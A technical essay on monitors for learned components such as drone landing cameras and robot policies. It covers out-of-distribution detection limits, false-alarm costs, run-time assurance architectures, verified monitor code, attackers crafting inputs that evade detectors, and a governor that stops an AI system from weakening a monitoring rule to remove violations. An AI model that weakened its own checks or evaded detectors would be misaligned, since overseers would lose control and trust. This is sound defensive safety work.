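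Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many detectors meant to recognise unfamiliar inputs rely on a classifier's uncertainty or its internal features, neither of which measures unfamiliarity. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns the features that distinguish them. If a picture of an aeroplane contains one of those features, the classifier may confidently label it a cat or a dog. It may also be uncertain about an ordinary dog that looks a little like a cat. Li and colleagues find that larger models and more data do not solve this problem.

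Dario and colleagues classify every monitor that reads the network's activations or outputs as an out-of-model-scope monitor, whatever its designers call it. But a monitor that reads the network's features can still miss its errors. In an image-classification test in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, one such monitor rejected about 23 per cent of both the wrong and the right answers, no better than chance. A monitor that used a separate autoencoder rejected 57 per cent of the wrong answers and 45 per cent of the right ones.

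The meaning of "out of model scope" also varies. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses the term for images that lack the internal features the network normally relies on to estimate position. By that definition, the monitor should discard the estimate for such an image even if it is correct.

Engineers still have a good reason to reject unfamiliar inputs. They trust a network because they have measured its error rate, and that measurement applies only to inputs like those in the test. If no test image showed snow, they don't know whether the network is right nine times in ten or one time in ten when it snows. As far as they can tell, a correct output in those conditions is luck, so rejecting it looks like a mistake only in hindsight. Naveed and colleagues describe a related practice, in which engineers who have no correct answers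 to check against use changes in the input data as a substitute for measured performance.

Monitors designed to detect errors have the same problem. Their detection rates come from tests, and *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* cautions that they apply only to the tested network and to conditions that the test data represent. In the landing study, the out-of-model-scope check caught 20 per cent of errors on ordinary images but only 6 per cent under strong noise.

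Guérin and colleagues had labels for their unusual images, so their experiments do not address this reply. They show that unfamiliarity is a poor substitute for error when an evaluator can measure both. A designer can accept that result and still want a warning when the measurements no longer apply. The literature survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) combines the two ideas by recommending that evaluators judge monitors by the errors they detect, but test them under every kind of unusual input that a safety analysis identifies.

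### What the learnability theorem rules out

Designers who want to detect unfamiliar inputs have to train the detector without examples of them. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, 2022) proved limits on what any training method can achieve under this restriction, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the results.

The theorems concern a family of situations and a set of detection rules, such as those a network of a given size can represent. Each situation has a distribution of familiar inputs, a distribution of unfamiliar ones, and a proportion in which they occur. Detection is learnable if some algorithm, given *n* familiar examples, produces a rule whose expected error exceeds that of the best rule in the set by at most *ε*(*n*). The bound *ε*(*n*) must shrink to zero as *n* grows and must be the same for every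 situation in the family. In the full version, the rule must also classify the familiar inputs correctly.

The first theorem is that detection is not learnable if the family includes every possible situation, except in the trivial case where all the rules draw the same line between familiar and unfamiliar. This is because the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar images can overlap. For example, half the images in each group might show the same dense fog, and a detector that classified all the others correctly would still be unable to tell the foggy ones apart.

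| Share of unfamiliar images | Error if the detector accepts fog | Error if it rejects fog |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 45% |
| 90% | 45% | 5% |

The training images are all familiar, so they contain no information about which row applies, however many there are. Whether the algorithm accepts or rejects fog, it is 40 percentage points worse than the best rule in one of the two situations.

The second theorem covers families without any overlap. Detection is still not learnable if three conditions hold:

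- For every input, at least one rule in the set would reject it.
- There is no finite limit on how many different inputs a rule can accept.
- The set of rules has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can divide into familiar and unfamiliar in every possible way.

Neural networks of a fixed size usually meet the third condition. A finite VC dimension normally ensures that learning is possible in ordinary classification, but not in out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, explain that non-overlapping distributions are not enough because any finite set of training examples is consistent with infinitely many situations, and an unfamiliar input could lie in any gap between the examples.

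Fang and colleagues prove similar results for the area under the ROC curve, so the problem remains even when the threshold is left open. If *d* is the VC dimension of the comparisons between two inputs that the scores can produce, (28*d* + 14) log(14*d* + 7) possible inputs are enough to make detection unlearnable by this measure. For *d* = 10, that is about 1,470 inputs if the logarithm is natural. With ten brightness levels per pixel, the four-pixel camera from the autoencoder example could produce 10,000 different images, which is more than this.

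Detection is still learnable when the number of possible inputs is finite, normal and anomalous inputs do not overlap, and the set of rules available to the detector includes almost every way of dividing the inputs. A digital camera has a finite number of possible images, but for 100,000 grey pixels with 256 levels each, that number has about 240,000 digits. No practical network could represent almost every way of dividing so many images.

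A more useful result assumes that the familiar data can follow only finitely many distributions and that input values are bounded. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each of these distributions, a single rule can come as close as desired to the lowest possible error on the familiar inputs and on every kind of unfamiliar input considered. This condition is easier to meet if designers consider only the changes they care about.

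Garov and Chaudhuri also show that a known gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs makes detection learnable if the required number of examples may differ between situations. If every unfamiliar input is more than a distance *τ* from all familiar ones, the detector can be set to accept only inputs within *τ* of a training example. It then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples fill the familiar region. If that region also has a known maximum width, the same number of examples is enough for every situation. Without the gap, detection can be unlearnable even if the number of examples may vary, which disproves a conjecture by Fang. For the drone, a gap may be realistic between landing pads and pictures of clothing, but not between haze and fog, because one gradually turns into the other.

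Fang and colleagues' theorems rule out any guarantee that one detection algorithm will work in every situation in a broad family. The theorems don't imply that a particular detector will miss snow, and they don't address detecting a neural network's errors. Fang and colleagues conclude that designers need different algorithms for different conditions.

### When bad frames are rare

In the landing study, one image in five was an error, so even random alarms would have been correct 20 per cent of the time. Errors in normal operation may be much rarer. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is bad, and a much better monitor detects 95 per cent of bad frames but also flags 1 per cent of good ones. At 30 frames a second, the camera produces 108,000 frames an hour.

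| Frames per hour | Total | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 10.8 | 10.3 | 0.5 |
| Good | 107,989 | 1,080 | 106,909 |

The share of alarms that are true is

(0.0001 × 0.95) / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.01) = 0.0094,

or just under 1 per cent. The other 1,080 alarms an hour are false, one every 3.3 seconds on average. Detecting every bad frame would barely change this, because the false alarms come from the good frames. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.0095 per cent. A rate of one false alarm an hour would require about 0.0009 per cent.

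The monitor's system-level measures are a safety gain of 0.000095, a residual hazard of 0.000005 and an availability cost of about 0.01. It removes 95 per cent of the hazard but rejects about 105 good frames for every bad one it catches. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the system responds to an alarm, since skipping a single frame may do almost no harm but aborting a landing is very disruptive.

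At this frequency of errors, the rates from the landing study would give a far worse result. With 48 per cent of errors caught and 39 per cent of correct images rejected, only about one alarm in 8,000 would be true. Testing a monitor on a set with many errors can therefore make its alarms look much more reliable than they would be in use.

Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring two alarms in a row before the system responds. If frames were independent, a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would produce two in a row at one position in 10,000, or about 11 times an hour. But if reflected sunlight causes false alarms in 30 consecutive frames, requiring a second alarm only delays the response by one frame. If all 1,080 false alarms an hour came in runs of this length, they would form 36 episodes, still more than three times the number of bad frames.

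## What happens after an alarm and what it costs

How many false alarms a system can tolerate depends on how it responds to them. Yet Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies of monitors for learned perception do not investigate what the system should do after an alarm.

### The run-time assurance architecture

Control engineers have worked on that question since the 1990s. In 1998, Seto and colleagues proposed the Simplex architecture, in which a simple controller that engineers can verify protects a more capable one that they cannot. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), also known as F3269-21, develops this idea into an architecture with five parts:

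- The complex function does the normal work. It is unassured, meaning that nobody has produced enough evidence to rely on it alone. It may be a learned component or a commercial product whose source code is unavailable.
- The input manager checks sensor data for consistency and passes on what the other parts may trust.
- The safety monitor looks for misbehaviour in the complex function, the aircraft or both, and chooses which function should be in control.
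- The switch passes on the commands of the chosen function and blocks the others.
- The recovery function produces commands intended to keep the aircraft in a safe state. There may be several.

All parts except the complex function must be assured, which is hard to achieve for a learned monitor.

ASTM also distinguishes a predefined bound from a trigger threshold. Crossing the bound counts as a failure of the whole arrangement, so the monitor acts at the threshold, which designers derive from the bound and set far enough inside it for the recovery to work.

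In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the coverage rule they helped draft for the standard. Every condition in which the complex function operates must have a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designers must develop it or prohibit operation in that condition. Even a perfect fog detector does not satisfy the rule if the drone has no safe way to fly in fog.

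### One alarm on the drone

Suppose a child runs onto the pad when the drone is at a height of 10 m and descending at 2 m/s. The complex function is the camera network and the controller that steers towards the reported pad. The recovery function stops the descent and makes the drone climb to 15 m, using only the altimeter and motion sensors. If it also used the camera network, one error in that network could disable both functions.

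When the detector's score for "pad occupied" passes its threshold, the monitor selects the recovery function. The switch now sends that function's commands to the motors. The camera network keeps running, but its output no longer affects the flight. The drone takes 3 m to stop, then climbs and hovers.

The 2017 edition of the standard distinguished temporary recoveries, after which the complex function regains control, from terminal ones, which last until the flight ends. A temporary recovery needs a separate rule for handing control back. If the drone resumed its descent as soon as the score fell below the alarm threshold, it might alternate between descending and climbing, which engineers call chattering. Widening the gap between the condition for raising the alarm and the condition for returning control prevents this. For example, the monitor could return control only at 15 m and after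 five seconds without an alarm.

The end of an alarm is also weak evidence that the hazard has gone. After the climb, the child may still be there but too small in the image for the detector to notice. The drone should therefore hand control back only if a check that works at 15 m shows that the pad is clear. It is also sensible to limit the number of attempts, because the 2017 edition treats repeated recoveries in one mission as a possible sign that the complex function is not working properly.

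*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024) gives formal conditions for switching safely from a complex function to a recovery function and back. It treats the complex function as a black box with a known maximum speed and uses a theorem prover to check that the whole system stays safe. One condition is that the monitor's ordinary rule must permit the complex function to run whenever the recovery function may hand back control. The proof allows for a monitor that checks only at intervals, but it assumes that each check is correct, so it does not cover a learned detector that misses a hazard such as a child.

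### The time budget

The alarm helps only if detection, switching and recovery all finish before the hazard causes harm. If the drone is at height *h*, descends at speed *v* and needs a distance *r* to recover, the time left for everything before the recovery takes effect is

(*h* − *r*) / *v*.

At 2 m/s, a system that is 10 m away and needs 3 m to recover has (10 − 3)/2 = 3.5 seconds before recovery must begin. A detector that needs three one-second windows uses 3 of those seconds. The 2017 edition also counts the delays in processing the sensor data, choosing a function and starting the recovery manoeuvre. The example below assumes 0.4 seconds for these delays.

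| Stage | Time used (s) | Height afterwards (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Child runs onto the pad | 0 | 10.0 |
| Detector collects three windows | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Monitor decides and switch changes over | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| Motors begin to respond | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Drone stops its descent | – | 0.2 |

The drone stops 20 cm above the ground, which satisfies the formula but is still too close to the child. If it has to stay at least 2 m up, only 2.5 seconds are available, and the detector needs 3. It may even need almost 4 seconds to collect three abnormal windows if the windows do not overlap and the child appears just after one has begun, because that window may look mostly normal.

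The designers could use a faster detector, but shorter windows usually mean more false alarms or more missed detections. They could also descend more slowly. At 1 m/s with the same braking force, the stopping distance falls to a quarter, or 0.75 m. With 2 m of clearance, the time budget becomes (10 − 2 − 0.75)/1 = 7.25 seconds, almost three times as long. A third option is to start watching the pad from higher up, if the detector can recognise a child from there.

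Slagel and colleagues work out a similar budget for a drone that meets another aircraft head-on. The recovery function moves the drone sideways, and the two must always be more than a distance *D* apart either lengthwise or sideways. If each flies at up to *V*, the monitor checks at least every *τ* seconds and the drone accelerates sideways at *A*, the recovery must start while the gap is still

*D* + 2*V*(*τ* + √(2*D*/*A*)).

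The square root is the time needed to move sideways by *D*. With *D* = 10 m, *V* = 10 m/s, *A* = 5 m/s² and *τ* = 0.5 seconds, the gap is 10 + 20 × 2.5 = 60 m. If the monitor checked only once a second, the gap would be 70 m. A slower monitor therefore makes the drone swerve earlier, and probably more often when there is no danger. The drone may return to its route once the other aircraft is more than 10 m behind it.

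### Which response tolerates which errors

A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per frame raises about six false alarms in the 600 frames of a one-minute landing. If it discards only the flagged outputs, the flight controller can bridge the gaps as long as they are scattered. If any alarm aborts the landing, and false alarms occur independently from frame to frame, almost every landing is aborted. To abort no more than one faultless landing in 100, the rate would have to be about 0.0017 per cent per frame, roughly 600 times lower.

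The limits in the table are rough judgements for the drone, not measurements.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | What it requires | False alarms it might tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard one output | One frame | Good outputs soon before and after | Several per landing |
| Use another sensor | Less precise guidance for a while | A sensor that fails for different reasons | Several per landing |
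| Slow down | A few seconds | Enough battery charge | About one per landing |
| Ask a person | A wait and the person's attention | A safe state in which to wait | A few per operator per hour |
| Stop or abort | A whole landing attempt | A safe recovery function | About one in 100 landings |

Discarding an output also limits the damage from a missed detection, because the controller averages over several frames and one bad position moves the drone only slightly. That advantage disappears when errors cluster: if glare causes 30 false alarms in a row, the drone has no position for three seconds and descends 6 m without guidance. Designers therefore need a second rule, such as slowing down after five discarded frames. Discarding is also a poor response when the output is a warning, such as the detection of a person in Schirmer's lidar cross-check.

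When an alarm has a known cause, the system can sometimes repair the input or the output. Ferreira and colleagues list networks that remove haze, raindrops or noise from an image, and propose that a system unsure whether it sees a car or a truck could report "vehicle". They also describe switching to a backup sensor after a fault. But removing noise does not help a network recognise an object it has never learned, and the network that cleans the image is itself a learned component that can fail.

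Asking a person works only if the system can wait for the answer. An operator who needs ten seconds to look at the image and answer cannot help a drone that must respond within 3.5 seconds, unless the drone stops first and asks while it hovers. Ferreira and colleagues similarly note that handing control of a car to the driver can be hazardous if the situation demands a fast reaction. A trained pilot who is already watching is a better recovery function. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an experimental aircraft that has a learning flight controller and has relied on a safety pilot in this way for two decades, but a delivery company could hardly employ a pilot for every drone.

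### Systems without a safe stop

After an alarm, a drone with rotors can hover until its battery runs low, but an aeroplane cannot, and emergency braking on a motorway may cause the accident it is meant to prevent. Ferreira and colleagues add that many systems that depend on cameras have no simple backup controller, because a backup would also need a learned component to interpret the surroundings. They consider this problem important and neglected.

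One solution is to choose an operation in which even a crash harms nobody. In its ALAADy study, the German Aerospace Center planned flights carrying up to a tonne of cargo over unpopulated land. The aircraft's monitor can hand control to a safety pilot or end the flight deliberately. Schirmer reports simulations of how much room is needed to end a flight this way. A gyrocopter, which has an unpowered rotor, cuts its engine and sinks in a spiral, and the designers had reserved a strip 1,200 m wide for this. In a tailwind of 12.4 m/s, some simulated gyrocopters drifted beyond the strip. Aeroplanes with parachutes stayed within a 400 m strip in every simulated wind. Schirmer concludes that the designers should widen the gyrocopter's strip or restrict flights in strong wind. Either change would make the recovery safer but reduce availability, and neither requires changing the detector.

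The right recovery also depends on the phase of flight. An aircraft might brake during take-off, open a parachute while cruising, and climb away for another attempt during landing. In Schirmer's example specification, the parachute opens only above 100 m and the climb is available only down to 10 m. A tool proves that the monitor can never request two of these recoveries at once, assuming, for example, that landings take place only inside the permitted area. Below 10 m, an alarm during landing triggers none of them. The coverage rule would require the designers to add a recovery for the last 10 m or to rely on something other than the unassured function there.

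### Whether stopping a robot is worth it

Stopping a robot arm in a laboratory is usually safe, so the only question is whether stopping saves more than it loses. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied this with two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. The main tests used LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated tasks with changes such as altered lighting or camera noise. Of the 1,562 recorded runs, 262 failed, all of them ending at the time limit of 220 steps.

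To find out when a run could still succeed, they saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy every 8 or 10 steps. They later restored each tested state at least four times and let the robot either continue or follow a fixed recovery script. In the script, the robot pauses, lowers and releases any object it holds, and draws back before trying again. They ran 128,340 of these trials in all. They counted a state as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the success rate was at least 50 per cent.

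| Policy and conditions | Failed runs | Recoverable at some point by continuing | Recoverable at some point with the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Plus | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, weakened by noise | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, weakened by more noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

The script more than doubled the number of recoverable failures in the first row and reduced it in the last two. The script takes 20 to 30 steps and can interrupt a movement that would have succeeded. Whether an alarm comes in time therefore depends on the response as well as on the robot's state. In the first row, the median last step at which a failure was still recoverable was 44 when the robot continued and 64 when it used the script. In the failures where a comparison was possible, every monitor raised more than half of its alarms too late for continuing to work.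 This counts less against the monitors than it might seem, because alarms at random times would also have come too late in about 73 per cent of recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures.

### The break-even false-alarm rate

In the researchers' simple cost model for stopping, an alarm ends the run, someone resets the scene at a cost of 1, and the robot starts a new attempt. Each time step costs *c*, chosen so that a successful run of median length costs 0.1. A failed run needs a reset anyway, so stopping it early saves only the remaining time.

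Let *p* be the share of runs that fail, *d* the share of failures the monitor catches, *F* the length of a failed run and *a* the average step at which the alarm comes. The average saving per attempt is

*p* · *d* · *c* · (*F* − *a*).

A false alarm adds a reset and a whole new task, which costs *C* on average without a monitor. It saves the *r* steps that the successful run still had to go. With a false-alarm rate *f* per successful run, the average loss per attempt is

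(1 − *p*) · *f* · (1 + *C* − *c* · *r*).

Setting the two equal gives the break-even rate:

*f*\* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] · *d* · *c* · (*F* − *a*) / (1 + *C* − *c* · *r*).

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues apply this to a monitor that measures the time since the robot's hand last moved more than 1 cm between checks. The monitor is a handwritten rule, not a learned detector.

| Quantity | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
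|---|---|---|
| Runs that fail, *p* | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Failures caught, *d* | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| Average alarm step in failures, *a* | 133 | 129 |
| Break-even false-alarm rate, *f*\* | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Measured false-alarm rate, *f* | 7.25% | 7.04% |

In 1,000 attempts by OpenVLA-OFT, about 137 fail and the monitor catches 121 of them. Each correct alarm saves 87 steps, equivalent to 0.09 resets, for a total saving of 10.8 resets. A false alarm wastes the equivalent of 1.24 resets, so nine false alarms cancel the saving. At the measured rate there are about 63 false alarms, which waste 78 resets. Over about 800 completed tasks, the net loss of 67 resets adds 0.0835 resets per task, an increase of 28 per cent over never stopping the robot.

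Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would lose money if it raised false alarms on more than 2.8 to 3.3 per cent of successful OpenVLA-OFT runs, or 2.0 to 2.4 per cent of successful π0.5 runs. The designers had set the monitor's thresholds for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, a common choice in such studies, so it would have lost money even if it had met that target.

Learned monitors did no better in the main tests. A detector modelled on *SAFE*, which reads the policy's activations, ranked failures well but raised false alarms on 26.5 per cent of successful runs, against a target of 5, and added 0.50 resets per task. For π0.5, a monitor that compares several sampled actions had a false-alarm rate of only 2.3 per cent but still added an estimated 0.02 resets per task. A rule that stops OpenVLA-OFT at step 168, without using any sensor, added 0.004, indistinguishable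 from zero. The monitors passed 61 of 75 comparisons on the usual measures of detection and timing, but none of the 15 comparisons of resets per task showed an advantage over never stopping.

Those usual measures are partly misleading here because elapsed time alone separates failures from successes, as it does in some of the *SAFE* tests. When the researchers looked only at an early part of each run, the handwritten monitor's area under the ROC curve fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

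Sending alarms to the recovery script instead of stopping the run reduced the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but the main tests still did not show a benefit. Monitoring became more worthwhile when failures were common. With a weakened policy that failed in 34 per cent of runs, the *SAFE*-style detector saved up to 0.04 resets per task. Choosing the threshold to minimise cost did not make the monitors worthwhile in the main tests, and in five of eight cases the chosen threshold produced no alarms.

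The break-even rates assume that a failure only wastes time and requires a reset. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues varied the value placed on time, and the handwritten monitor produced a net loss at every value they tried. They did not include damage, which their simulated failures never caused. If each failure of OpenVLA-OFT also caused damage equivalent to *H* resets, and a correct alarm always prevented that damage, the formula would add *H* to the saving per caught failure in the numerator and 0.16*H* to the cost of a new task. At *H* = 1, the break-even rate rises from 1 to about 11 per cent, and *H* = 0.6 is enough to justify the measured rate of 7.25 per cent. For a drone above a child, *H* is far larger, so many more false alarms are acceptable, but only if the alarm comes early enough to prevent the harm.

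## Whether a learned monitor can be trusted as a safety component

When a missed alarm could kill someone, designers need evidence that the monitor will work. They added the monitor because nobody could verify the neural network that processes the camera images. If the monitor is also a trained network, it has the same problem, and adding a second monitor to watch the first would only repeat it. A learned monitor also has two properties that Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, say distinguish learned software from conventional software: learning involves chance, and data, not written instructions, determine the behaviour.

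The white paper also lists three kinds of error that come with any trained model. The drone's detector might be too simple to separate clear pads from occupied ones. Its training photographs are only a sample of the pads it will encounter. Training may also settle on a poor solution when a better one exists.

The usual reply is that a monitor has an easier task. The camera network has to output a position, whereas the monitor only has to classify that position as reliable or not, and can be set to reject doubtful cases. The monitor can also be much simpler than the network, as box monitors are. And if the network rarely fails, even a mediocre monitor removes some of the remaining risk.

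However, a simpler output does not always mean a simpler task. To judge whether a reported position is wrong, the monitor needs some information about where the pad is. To judge whether the pad is clear, it has to recognise children, dogs, crates and anything else on it, while the camera network only has to recognise pads. Simple code does not guarantee simple behaviour either. A box monitor takes its limits from training images and compares them with values from the network it is checking. The reply is most convincing for checks like the lidar comparison, where engineers can state a physical relation, but those checks need little or no learning.

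### When the component and the monitor fail together

Suppose the camera network fails dangerously in 1 landing in 1,000, and the monitor misses 1 in 100 of these failures, whatever their cause. An undetected failure then occurs in 1 landing in 100,000. But fog may cause half of the network's failures and blind the monitor as well. Let *f* be the network's failure rate, *s* the share of failures that also blind the monitor, and *m* the monitor's missed-detection rate for the others. The rate of undetected failures is

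*f* · [*s* + (1 − *s*) · *m*].

| Share of failures that blind the monitor | Undetected failures |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 50,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,200 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |

If only 1 per cent of the failures are shared, the rate doubles. If 50 per cent are shared, improving the monitor on the other failures barely helps. Cutting *m* from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 lowers the rate only from 1 in 1,980 to 1 in 1,998.

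Independence also determines how much testing the designers need. If they could assume it, about 3,000 landings without a network failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that *f* is at most 1 in 1,000. About 300 failures, all detected, would show the same for a missed-detection rate of 1 in 100, and those failures could come from a simulator. Without that assumption, they have to test the network and monitor together, and it takes about 300,000 landings without an undetected failure to show a rate of at most 1 in 100,000. A network with no monitor would need the same number of landings to show the same failure rate, so the monitor may well make the drone safer without reducing the testing needed to demonstrate it.

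The landing study by Dario and colleagues measured a case in which a monitor and the network it checks did not fail independently. Strong image noise made the runway network fail far more often, and the check on its last layer then caught a smaller share of the failures.

Designers can reduce such dependence by giving the monitor different information. A monitor that reads the network's activations uses the same camera, the same training images and most of the same layers as the network. A separate autoencoder has its own layers but usually shares the camera and the images, so if those images contain no snow, neither network has been trained on snow. A lidar check shares none of these, although heavy fog can disturb both the lidar and the camera.

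### What a proof can cover

Engineers can prove much more about the conventional part of a monitor than about the learned part. They can translate a plain temporal formula into a small state machine and check the program directly. Richer languages need more work. *Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications* (Finkbeiner, Oswald and colleagues, 2020) describes a compiler for Lola, the language from which RTLola developed. The compiler turns a specification into a Rust program and adds the conditions that each part of the program must satisfy. A separate tool, Viper, then tries to prove these conditions automatically.

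The compiler works out which streams depend on which and orders the calculations accordingly, because the wrong order can produce wrong values. Suppose stream *b* starts at 1 and increases by 1 at each step, and stream *a* is always the current value of *b* plus 1. The values of *a* should be 2, 3, 4 and so on, but if the program calculates *a* before updating *b*, it gets 1, 2, 3 instead. Before the monitor runs, the compiler also works out how much memory it will need.

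A successful proof shows that, for a trace of any length, the monitor computes the output that the specification defines, causes no memory faults and never gets stuck in an endless calculation. In tests on specifications from the literature, the method always either produced a proof or found an error in the specification. But proving was slow, and the time varied greatly even between runs on the same monitor.

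These proofs cover Lola, which processes its inputs in regular steps, but not RTLola's real-time windows. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) leaves extending them to RTLola for further research. For the RTLola monitor on the DLR aircraft, Baumeister and colleagues instead claim formal guarantees that the monitor will not fail while running. The monitor's compiler also labels each line of the circuit description with the part of the specification it implements, which helps a reviewer but does not prove the translation correct.

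A monitor can be translated correctly from a specification that is itself wrong. One of the Lola specifications warns if a drone's altitude is below 200 in the previous, current and next readings, and treats a missing reading as 0. The first step has no previous reading, so two low readings are enough to trigger a warning that should require three. A proof that the program matches the specification would not catch this error, because the error is in the specification. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) distinguishes verifying a monitor's compiled code from validating that the monitor enforces what its designers intended. Its tool, CopilotVerifier, does the verification by proving that a compiled C program behaves exactly like its specification in the monitoring language Copilot. Engineers can submit the proof as evidence for certification.

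### Errors in a monitor that engineers already trusted

Unlike these compilers, R2U2 is a single program that interprets any formula engineers load into it, so they can verify the program once instead of once per specification. In *Towards a Safe, Verified Runtime Monitor for Embedded Systems*, Aurandt, Jones and Rozier rewrote R2U2 in Rust and proved its operators correct by hand, finding several errors in earlier versions as they did so.

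Some of the errors were in the queues that carry verdicts from one part of a formula to the next. For example, in the formula "altitude above 5 m, and pad reported within five steps", the first part has a verdict immediately, but the second may need five more steps, so the monitor needs a queue with six places to hold the altitude verdicts until then. In the original design, a queue with one place never returned a verdict. Version 3.0 still contained errors, but two extra places in every queue concealed them.

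Aurandt and colleagues then used Verus, a tool that checks Rust code against stated conditions, to verify the code of 25 operators. Verus found several places where an integer calculation could overflow. Adding 1 to the largest number a variable can hold would have produced the smallest, which could make a violated limit look satisfied. The new version keeps the variable at its largest number and sets a warning flag.

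Verus could not verify some parts of the program, including code that uses floating-point numbers. Anomaly scores are usually floating-point numbers, so even comparing a score with its threshold would be unverified. The verification also did not cover the compiler that translates formulas into instructions for R2U2. To compensate, Aurandt and colleagues tested the future-time operators exhaustively. On a small microcontroller, the average latency was between 2.5 and 8 milliseconds, depending on the set of formulas. That is fast enough for ten frames a second, but the average does not put a bound on the worst case.

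| Question about the monitor | Available evidence |
|---|---|
| Does the code compute what the formula defines? | Proof, for some languages and operators |
| Will it stay within its memory? | Calculation before deployment |
| Will it respond in time? | Timing analysis or measurement on the actual hardware |
| Can a tiny change to a familiar image cause a false alarm? | Proof, for changes up to a chosen size |
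| Does the formula express what the designers want? | Review and tests |
| Does the score rise when the drone is in danger? | Tests only |

The proof in the fourth row is Cheng's proof for activation monitors. No comparable proof is possible for the last row, because nobody has formally defined danger in terms of pixels. If such a definition existed, designers could monitor it directly and would not need a learned score.

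### Inputs chosen to deceive a detector

The failure rates so far are based on the assumption that no attacker chooses the inputs. An attacker can look for inputs that make the camera network err but still appear normal to the detector. In the formula for undetected failures, *s* then approaches 1, and the rates measured on ordinary flights no longer apply. Attackers can also try to cause false alarms. If every alarm aborts the landing, an attacker who can reliably trigger them can stop all deliveries to a pad without endangering the drone.

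Measured detection rates for attacks can therefore be misleading. Cai and Koutsoukos's detectors caught every run with misleading lines painted on the road, but those lines targeted the driving network, not the detectors. The result does not show how the detectors would perform against an attacker who also tried to evade them. Cheng's proof covers only false alarms, so it gives no guarantee about missed attacks. A second type of sensor probably offers better protection because the attacker has to deceive both sensors in ways that agree.

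### Who may change a deployed monitor

A monitor that worked well at first may need changing later. Suppose a hospital requires that at least 90 per cent of low-oxygen alarms lead to a recorded intervention within three minutes. After a staffing change, interventions take longer and the monitor reports many violations. The monitor cannot distinguish an outdated rule from worse care. If a learning system could rewrite the rule freely, it could remove the violations by weakening the requirement.

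Lanotte (2026), in *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, lets an AI system propose changes but not make them. Before deployment, the designers fix a protected trigger (such as alarms that the hospital classes as critical), a protected response (such as a recorded intervention) and the permitted time limits and success rates. A conventional program, the governor, then handles each change:

- It asks for proposals when the success rate under the current rule has dropped.
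- It rejects any proposal that alters the protected parts or goes beyond the permitted values, and selects one of the rest.
- It tests this candidate only on alarms that occur after the selection, while the old rule stays in force.
- It activates the candidate if the evidence is strong enough, both for all alarms together and for the protected ones separately.

The governor needs new data because the AI system chose the candidate for how well it fitted the old data. It also has to allow for checking the result after every alarm. After *q* outcomes with an observed success rate *p̂*, it therefore uses the lower bound

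*p̂* − √(ln(1/δ_q) / 2*q*), where δ_q = 6δ / (π²*q*²).

This is Hoeffding's margin with the error probability δ divided among all possible sample sizes. The shares δ_q add up to δ because the sum of 1/*q*² over all positive whole numbers is π²/6. In a simulation with a required success rate of 90 per cent, a candidate with a true rate of 89.9 per cent passed an ordinary test in 190 of 1,000 runs when the test was repeated after every outcome. With the corrected bound, it never passed. However, a candidate with a true rate of 98 per cent then needed a median of 1,461 outcomes to pass, instead of 54.

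The separate test for protected cases addresses a failure that an overall rate can hide. If 1 per cent of alarms are critical and all of those go unanswered, the overall success rate can still be 99 per cent. In a simulation of this situation, a governor that checked only the overall rate activated the candidate in all 200 runs, while one that applied both tests never activated it. The AI system ranked candidates by their predicted overall success and had no information about the protected cases, so it was not trying to cheat.

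Lanotte also simulated the hospital example, with invented probabilities instead of patient data. The AI system proposed extending the time limit from three to eight units. Under the new limit, 95.3 per cent of all alarms but only 60.8 per cent of critical ones would count as successes. The overall test accepted the change after 3,321 alarms, while the combined test never did. The governor needed no data to reject another proposal, which would have removed the recorded intervention from the rule.

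Protecting rare cases makes changes slow. With the settings in one of Lanotte's examples, the governor needs 928 protected outcomes without a failure to establish a 90 per cent success rate. If 1 per cent of alarms are critical, that takes about 92,800 alarms. In another simulation, the governor did not activate a candidate in any of 100 long runs, even though the candidate's true success rate of 92 per cent on protected cases met the requirement. Because the governor allows only one candidate for each version of the rule, a candidate that never passes also blocks every later proposal.

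Changes do not apply retroactively. If an alarm occurs under the three-minute limit, the monitor applies that limit to it even if the eight-minute limit takes effect a minute later. Otherwise, the same events could count as a success or a failure depending on when the governor made the change.

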